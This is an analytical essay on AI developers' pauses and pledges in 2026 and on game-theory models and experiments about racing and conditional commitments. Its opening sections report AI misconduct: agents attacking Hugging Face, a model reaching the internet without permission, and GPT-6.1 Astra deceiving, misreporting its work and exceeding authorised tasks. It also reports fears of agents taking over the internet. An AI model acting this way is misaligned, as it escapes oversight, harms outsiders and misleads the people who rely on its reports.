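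OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. The pause was short but useful, because the company found ways out it had not known about. OpenAI itself decided when the work was finished. In a separate pilot review, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

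On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

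OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time, though no escape or attack had forced it to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Still, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, so it lost a product launch but not the research behind it. OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back, because customers would have had little use for a model that exceeded its instructions and then gave a false account of its work.

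### Amodei's September essay

Anthropic also had incidents in 2026. At the end of August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks (such environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks).

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the whole field to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's had been, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called Anthropic's incidents similar but less severe, and wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack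 had happened to it.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount an attack, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models can do both, and he now believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

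His plan had three steps, and in September Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for anyone else. It agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who make a developer's conduct easier to check but do not slow the developer down, so it made no unconditional promise to go slower. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This depends on competitors, and also on governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step requires cooperation with authoritarian governments.

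### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, at least six weeks later, and would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

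Holding back took some of Anthropic's staff away from building and running its models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and delayed full internal use of one frontier model. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, a pause that Freedom Bunker says will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse.

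The 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help with capabilities research is an experiment with a smaller, more specific effect. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's reasoning that even a short delay prevents "the tightest version of the RSI [recursive self-improvement] loop", in which a new model starts improving its successor immediately. The delay also gives human researchers some time to study the model first.

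The two-week wait probably slows Anthropic little at present, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. They would lose less than three days of work at the old pace if the new model made them 20% faster, and two full weeks if it doubled their speed. The rule therefore slows Anthropic most when self-improvement is strongest, which is sensible.

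Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for substantially more capable models, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he recommends for everyone. He admits that this is much shorter and says the company may lengthen it. The gap makes sense if Anthropic can accept a long wait only when competitors have to wait too, in which case 14 days is roughly as long as it is prepared to wait alone.

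| Restraint in 2026 | What prompted it | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet without permission | 11 days | Security tests with agents |
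| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | Cancelled | Further training of the underlying model |
| Anthropic, riskier training environments (August) | Concerns about alignment and security | Several weeks | Other training |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model (November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
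| Anthropic, use of new models in capabilities research (November) | The risk of recursive self-improvement | 14 days for each model | Safety and security work |

None of these measures depended on what a competitor did. InfoCom reports that OpenAI stressed that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In their published policies, however, both companies cite a careless competitor as a reason to hold back less. On this evidence, a developer will sometimes accept a delay of a few weeks even when it might have used its policy as an excuse to carry on.

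### Whether anyone has given way to a competitor

In 2026 no developer gave way to a competitor as OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause describes. In every case above, the company acted because of the risks of its own models and intended to return to the race. Neither company transferred staff or computing power to the other or suggested that the other should finish first.

OpenAI seems to have moved further from the stop-and-assist idea. In the November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wanted "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, and rejected a race with a single winner. The stop-and-assist clause assumes that one project is about to finish and that the others should help it finish safely. OpenAI could still hold both views, for example by helping a rival through the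 last stage on condition that the rival shared the result, but it has not proposed anything like that.

Anthropic's written duties also remained untested in 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic's policy also uses a comparison with the past to define a "highly capable" model, so the company may be close to that threshold. But Amodei presented the six-week delay as a proactive choice, and the policy's duties apply only if Anthropic also has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful.

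It is hard to infer from these cases what a company would do if a competitor were about to build AGI. In 2026 restraint meant a delay of a few weeks or a missed product launch, and the companies expected to recover. A company that yielded under the Charter might never regain its position, so one that would accept a six-week delay might still refuse to yield. A developer that resisted even short delays in an ordinary year might also behave better if it thought a disaster was close.

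### What competitors matched

The best example of one developer copying another's restraint is OpenAI's commitment to embedded evaluators. When Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September, Altman replied almost immediately, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to UA.News, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support. Amodei's "race to the top" predicts this kind of copying, but evaluators are a much smaller burden on a developer than a delay. Even so, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them full access, which Mowshowitz attributes to the companies' need to protect intellectual property and to the expense and annoyance.

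OpenAI was already working towards the proposal it published on 30 November, so it is not a clear second example, even though it appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new level of capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of AI progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Amodei's essay may have affected the timing of OpenAI's proposal, but it cannot have been the source of the idea.

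The two companies also offered different things. Reece thinks Amodei worries about how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it becomes. In response to the six-week delay, OpenAI pointed to its September pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", but offered no new delay. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea".

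OpenAI had made a related promise in a September policy post, arguing that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". In the same post, it said it was aiming to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. A company could easily keep this promise while its research got steadily faster, as long as people remained formally in charge.

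The timing of the pauses suggests little coordination. OpenAI had resumed training its frontier models at least a month before Anthropic's delay began. If developers take turns to pause, each loses some ground to the others, but the frontier as a whole never slows down. A joint two-week pause might do more for safety than two separate pauses of the same length, and each company would lose less ground to the other.

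### What competitors released in the meantime

Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 while OpenAI's most capable models were idle. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI announced even more powerful models in the months after its pause, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*.

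These releases show that other companies did not stop when one held back, but they are weak evidence that anyone exploited the restraint. Developers take many months to prepare a model, so Google must have begun work on the Gemini 4 series before Anthropic put off its pretraining, and Anthropic could hardly have built Sonnet 5.5 in the eight days since OpenAI's pause began. Showing exploitation would require evidence that a rival sped up its plans, spent more or won customers because another company held back. The effect of Anthropic's delay, if there is one, should appear in 2027, when its next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

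### The employees' letter and the White House Accord

The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government-backed tools for pacing that would apply to every developer, not for their own companies to stop alone. Constantin puts the number of staff signatories in July at 1,134, and more have signed since. Some signatories used much stronger language than the letter did. Axios reports that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and argued that developers must coordinate to survive.

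The letter is evidence that many employees would support their company slowing down, at least if its competitors had to slow down too. Staff therefore seem somewhat less likely to block a promised pause. The letter is weaker evidence of whether they would accept a unilateral pause or agree to work for a rival.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes an agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Controls and auditors might reveal that a company is taking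 too much risk, but they do not oblige it to pause or to help a competitor.

### Doubts about the pauses, and the companies' replies

Critics can fairly say the pauses were short. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two would make a large difference to safety, and no company has given up more than a small fraction of that time. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent speed held for a year, a company that stopped all research for six weeks of that year would still make as much progress as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic has also continued smaller-scale research, although Amodei says this will by no means make up all of the lost time.

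He replies that six weeks is substantial when American developers are so close together, since it would be about half of a three-month lead. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic sacrifices nothing by delaying. It doesn't show that the delay does much for safety, because a delay can set one company back and still have almost no effect on when the most dangerous models arrive.

Others question the motive. Amodei published his essay 11 days after Anthropic's stock market listing, at what UA.News calls a sensitive time. The shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, and on the day of the essay they rose 15.9% to $106.45. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, but the rise may have had little to do with safety. Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that this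 passage drew attention as shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. The share price therefore doesn't show whether the delay was sincere, or even costly.

OpenAI paused training after two dangerous incidents. A company whose agents have just attacked outsiders has to stop for security, reputational and legal reasons, whatever it thinks about racing. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* compares the two companies' accounts, noting that Anthropic called its delay proactive while OpenAI's pause followed a breach. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint, though OpenAI's pauses show that a developer can stop its most important work within days when it has to. OpenAI's strongest example of restraint without a breach is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, although it also had commercial reasons to do so.

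The harshest critics think the real aim is to shape the law. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written around large developers would let them keep out new competitors, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry leader writes the rules to protect itself. UA.News also reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that capture normally happens slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public.

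Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as self-protection alone, although he may expect the rules he proposes to hurt competitors more than Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and developers to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. Both proposals would leave Anthropic more exposed than a single federal standard would.

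## What formal models say about conditional promises

No developer gave way to a rival in 2026, so nobody could observe whether doing so would have benefited the developer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a partial substitute. A modeller specifies what each developer wants, knows and can do, then works out which combinations of choices are Nash equilibria, meaning that no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. The results apply only to developers that fit the model's assumptions, and the modeller cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether real developers do.

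### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

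Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it. But it also raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. Adding teams reduces safety, because each team would probably not have won anyway and so has less to lose by trimming its precautions. More enmity also reduces safety, because it increases the gain from winning. A larger µ increases safety, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking.

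Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the lead is ∆, the most safety it can maintain is ∆/e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it.

The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

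| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because some teams learn that they need to take risks to win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without cutting corners, and a leader that can see a rival close behind may lose if it is careful. In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, but the order of the other two cases can change. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot (high µ), because a weak team is then unlikely to beat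 many rivals.

The formula for the leader's safety supports the reasoning behind OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up will be only 30% safe. If the runner-up withdraws and the next team is 0.8 behind the leader, the leader can be 80% safe. But if the next team is 0.35 behind, the withdrawal raises the leader's safety only to 35%.

### When giving way pays: a worked example

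In this invented example, you run a developer that is racing one rival. A safe win by you is worth 100 to you, a safe win by the rival is worth 60 (an enmity of 0.4 in the model above) and a catastrophe is worth 0. If you both race, the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If you yield, the rival can take more care and the risk falls to 10%.

If you have an even chance of winning, a race without a catastrophe is worth 80 to you on average, halfway between 100 and 60. Racing is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 = 48, and yielding is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. Yielding is the better choice, even though you give up your chance of winning.

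If your chance of winning is p, racing is worth 0.6 × (100p + 60(1 − p)) = 36 + 24p. This is less than the 54 you get from yielding as long as p is below 75%, so yielding can be better even when you would probably beat the rival. The result also depends on how much you value the rival's safe win. If that value is v and the odds are even, racing is worth 30 + 0.3v and yielding is worth 0.9v, so yielding is better only if v is above 50.

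The improvement in safety also has to be large. If a developer has an even chance of winning and values its rival's win at 60, yielding is better only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40% to below 20%.

The example so far has had only two developers. Suppose a third takes your place with probability q, and the risk then stays at 40%. You think less of this developer, so its win is worth only 30 to you. If it has even odds against your rival, yielding is then worth 0.6 × 45 = 27. Across both cases, yielding is worth 54 − 27q, which drops below 48 once q exceeds about 22%. With several American developers only a few months apart in late 2026, the real probability may well have been higher. Kaplan gave this argument for dropping Anthropic's pledge, and in this example a modest chance of replacement is enough to make it a good one.

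A rival with the same values and even odds would also rather yield than race, but it would much prefer that you yield, because winning at 10% risk is worth 90 to it. Each of you may therefore keep racing in the hope that the other gives in. An agreement made before anyone knows who will lead could prevent this. Suppose you both commit to giving way if you are behind when AGI is near. If each of you is equally likely to be ahead, the agreement is worth 72 to each, compared with 48 for a race. This may be the strongest argument for a stop-and-assist clause, but it requires promises from both sides, and OpenAI made its promise alone.

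### How "I will if you will" changes the outcome

In the first part of that example, a developer would want to yield even if it had promised nothing. Promises matter more when stopping benefits the group but each developer loses more than it gains by stopping, as with the five developers who each lost 10 by delaying and gave everybody 4. With two players, this is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment brings about mutual cooperation in it. If one developer binds itself to stop whatever happens, its rival does best by carrying on.

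The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that people can gain by binding themselves, because others then have to adapt. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes his advice that a player who wants to influence another "must commit himself to a conditional choice". One way to commit is to give an agent instructions that nobody can revoke. The commitment only works if the other side sees it before choosing and believes it is irreversible. A company has not made an irreversible commitment if its board can vote to amend the policy.

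If two AI developers each promise to stop if the other stops, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that when both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match each other, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both refuse to. Other combinations of promises cannot be kept. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

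They solve this by making each promise depend on what the other side has promised, not on what it does. They give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. The tough lawyer always fights, while the flexible lawyer cooperates if the other lawyer is also flexible and fights otherwise. Each spouse can then safely hire the flexible lawyer, and the couple settles. A developer could similarly file a commitment to stop if, and only if, its rival has filed the same commitment.

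The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had worked out a version of this idea in 2004, which he called program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that will choose on its behalf. The programs read each other's code before deciding, as *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) explains. A program could cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself and refuse otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would detect the change and refuse to cooperate. Tennenholtz assumed that the code is fully visible and that each program carries out its decision automatically. But outsiders cannot read the intentions of a company's board, and the board can change its mind after learning what the outsiders intend.

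Kalai and colleagues proved a much more general result for two players. If an outcome, or a random mixture of outcomes, gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent, some set of conditional commitments makes it stable. This holds even if both players remain free to commit to nothing. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a well-known one about repeated games, in which players cooperate because they fear retaliation in later rounds. The commitment version needs no later rounds, which makes it useful for AGI, where a developer that loses the race may have no chance to retaliate.

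The theorem also covers games in which only one side can have the prize. In one example, two players can each fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. No single outcome gives both players more than 2, but they can expect 5 each if they commit to a joint lottery that decides who relinquishes. The agreement worth 72 in the worked example works similarly, except that the state of the race decides who relinquishes.

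The theorem shows that good outcomes can be stable, but it applies equally to many poor ones, so it does not imply that developers are likely to find a good arrangement. Kalai and colleagues call their commitment devices "mathematical constructs" that may not be natural in real life. They assume that each device can recognise the other and will do what it was set up to do. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* similarly criticises this line of work because players may find it impractical to reveal their strategies or source code.

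The most practical form of the idea is an assurance contract, which takes effect only when enough parties have signed. Until then it binds nobody, so a developer can sign early without the risk of stopping alone. If the five developers each promise to delay only if the other four do, they have in effect signed an assurance contract with a threshold of five.

A single developer can block that contract by refusing to sign. If four signatures are enough, the four signatories each get 16 − 10 = 6 and the fifth gets 16 for doing nothing, so every developer would like to be the one left out. Three signatories would each still gain 2, but two would each lose 2. Any assurance contract also needs a public count of signatures. It solves the problem of who goes first, but a signatory can still cheat, so it needs some way to detect a breach and a court or other body to enforce the terms.

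### Penalties only for those who signed

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that can sign a safety agreement and then break it. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and, in the paper's main example, 1.5 times as fast. If the winner has worked unsafely, it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

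One model simulates a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most, rather than acting as perfectly rational players. Each developer chooses whether to sign an agreement to work safely, and whether to actually do so. The agreement binds a pair only if both sign. If a signatory then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down as a penalty. Some signatories will punish a partner that cheats, even though this slows the punisher down too. Without an agreement, these punishers work unsafely.

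The best policy depends on the probability of disaster. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group do best by taking risks when that probability is below about 33%. Above about 78%, safe developers prevail without any rules. Between these figures, everyone would be better off if all worked safely, but unsafe developers tend to take over.

Voluntary commitments work better than punishing all unsafe work in two situations. The first is when the risk is low and punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little. Blanket punishment then suppresses innovation that would have benefited the group, whereas under voluntary commitments a developer can openly refuse to sign and take its risks without penalty. The second is when the risk is in the middle range and punishment burdens the punisher heavily. Blanket punishment then leaves a lot of unsafe work in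 place. Commitments reduce that unsafe work, because the punishers work safely with fellow signatories and refuse to be exploited by anyone else. The main attraction of the scheme is that a regulator does not need to know the level of risk in advance.

Commitments do less well when the penalties are weak. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, developers that sign and then cut corners can survive in the population. When the researchers halved the penalty imposed by an institution, commitments also did less to prevent unsafe work in the middle range. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one way to make punishment effective. (Laboratory experiments with people have also found that commitments encourage cooperation.)

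A more basic problem with applying these results to AGI is that, in the model, a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk and harms no one else. This is why the group can do well by tolerating a risk of up to 33%. If a disaster would harm everyone, honesty alone would not make a refusal to sign acceptable. The simulation also lets developers learn from many races, whereas a handful of real companies may get only one. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the ordinary race to release products than about the last stage before AGI.

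### Whether rivals can sustain a pause

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two companies might keep going when both would like to stop.

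In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will notice and prefer to stop as well. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, so knowing about a close rival only leads them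 to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so a firm that knows its rival is watching can stop without being left behind. Their assumption suits conditional promises better, because a conditional promise is a plan to respond.

Better information does not always help, though. The firms may also suspect each other of being the kind that never stops, whatever the risk. If trust is low, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can then make stopping at once unstable, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If detection is faster still, stopping at once becomes stable again.

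A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to what Amodei calls pacing. The firms can slow down, pause and resume at any time. They risk disaster only while the most capable AI is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Disaster again ends both firms' profits, and the firms ignore any harm to the rest of society. If they cared about that harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

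The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a number for how dangerous it is to race ahead from the safety threshold. In one example, safety advances at half the top speed of development, and a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. The firms then cannot sustain pacing if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Above 1, they can, and racing at all times is no longer stable. Between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing at all times are stable. At 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns slightly less than if it kept racing (0.3396 compared with 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit), but slowing down is the better choice if the rival will join it in pacing.

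In this middle range, promises could matter a great deal, because the same two firms, facing the same risk, may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up.

The threat is weaker if firms can hide their most capable models. A firm that races secretly builds a lead that grows until its rival detects it and reacts. Pacing can then survive only if rivals detect racing quickly enough, or if the effective hazard is so high that a firm would pace even without the threat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could speed up detection. This is a stronger reason for a developer to admit them than good publicity, since a firm that can prove it is pacing gives its rivals less reason to race.

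These results support pacing but offer little support for the stop-and-assist clause. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower races to catch up, whereas OpenAI's clause has the developer that is behind stop and help the leader finish. A leader that waits gives up its advantage, but its profits can keep growing once both firms are pacing together. A follower that stopped for good would still earn profits in this model, but they would shrink as the leader advanced, and it would gain nothing from the leader's success.

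Differences in strength can also stop a pause from spreading. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which deals with states, describes a case in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, the temptation to cut corners is strongest, and both may race even though they expect it to end badly. Frontier developers are closer to this second case, since they are often only a few months apart. The choice also depends on how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be, so a country or company that underestimates the danger will race when a better-informed one would stop.

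### Merging with a rival or helping it

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger. A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), gives this some support. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. The paper concludes only that consolidation and commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

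Helping a rival that stays in the race may have the opposite effect. Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats the race to AGI as a contest in which each side tries to act first. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the risk of one does not change the advantage of being first. Both may therefore race even when the expected result, including the risk, is a loss.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, adds cooperation to this model. When two developers share computing power, data and research, both reach AGI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Unless they have to pay for the extra risk, their cooperation increases the expected harm. Kapelko proposes a broker that arranges such deals, charges a fee equal to the added expected harm and spends the money on alignment research. The scheme fails if too much of that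 research also makes AI more capable.

Kapelko's model applies to the second half of the stop-and-assist clause, but not to a full merger or a developer that withdraws, because both partners in the model keep racing. If OpenAI stopped, the leader would have more time to be careful, but if it also handed over its engineers and data centres, the leader could use them to finish sooner. Limiting the assistance to safety would avoid some of this risk, but the Charter does not do so.

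### Cheap talk, overstated safety and self-serving estimates

Economists call a promise without a penalty cheap talk because it doesn't change what a developer gains by breaking it. In the worked example, racing becomes the better choice once the developer's chance of winning exceeds 75%. If the developer were certain to win, racing would be worth 60 and yielding 54, so it would take a penalty of at least 6 to make the developer keep its promise. If a safe win, which is worth 100 in the example, were worth $1 trillion to the developer, the penalty would have to be at least $60 billion, and the $1 billion that Alder placed in escrow would not be enough.

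If racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, a developer that expects its rival to pace has no reason to break its own promise, so a public announcement might be enough to get both to pace, even if nothing enforces it. Much of the disagreement about voluntary pledges is over whether developers are in this situation or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would keep racing even if it were sure the others had stopped.

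If the promise depends on the rival being safe, the rival has a reason to exaggerate how safe it is. Suppose it claims that the risk will be 10% if you yield, but the true figure is 25%. Yielding is then worth only 45 to you, less than the 48 from racing, while a rival with the same values as you gets 75 instead of 48. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result about conditional promises to players with private information. In that case, the promises can achieve only outcomes in which no player gains by misreporting what they know. A clause that relies on a rival's own account of its safety does not meet this condition.

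Inspection could help, but a rival may not want to open its records to a competitor that might read them and keep racing. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies players who commit to disclose private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. The rival might, for example, show its safety tests only to a developer already bound to stop if the results are good. In some cases this leads to efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure cannot achieve. These commitments are also abstract, and a real version would need an inspector that both companies trusted.

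Even an honest developer could get its own side of the calculation wrong. If it puts its chance of winning at 70%, racing is worth 52.8 and it should yield. At 80%, racing is worth 55.2 and it should race. Few companies could estimate their chances that precisely, and staff who have spent years trying to win will tend to favour the higher figure. The value of a rival's success is even easier to get wrong. If the developer rates it at 45 instead of 60, racing beats yielding at even odds, and a company founded on the belief that it is more responsible than its competitors will find reasons to rate it low. An outside panel could estimate the odds more neutrally, but it is hard to see how it could tell a company how much to value a competitor's success.

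## Experiments and statistical studies of pledges

In the formal models, an unenforced promise can work if each side wants to hold back whenever the other does, but it fails in a prisoner's dilemma. Economists have tested this by paying people to play both kinds of game. Other researchers have checked what chemical companies, carmakers and AI developers did after making public promises.

### A danger threshold in a known place

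In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group fell short of a threshold number of chips, a "catastrophe" cost each member around €15. Before contributing, the players pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the pledges and knew they were not binding.

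Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or an unknown number between 100 and 200, which a spinning wheel determined after the players contributed. The loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

| Version | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Players who gave less than they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
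| Known threshold, known loss | 14.7 | 15.1 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| Known threshold, uncertain loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold, known loss | 15.8 | 7.7 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold, uncertain loss | 15.5 | 8.0 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but gave about half as much. Those who knew it had a stronger financial incentive to keep their promises. Suppose you have promised 15 chips, the threshold is 150, and your nine partners each give 15. Giving your chips costs you €6, but if you keep the money, the group misses the threshold and you lose more than €15.

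If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip contributed in that range cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also earns each player €0.05, so it is worth €2 to the ten players together. But it costs the contributor €1 once their cheap chips are used up. Each player therefore does better by keeping the expensive chips, even though the group would do best if everyone contributed everything, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

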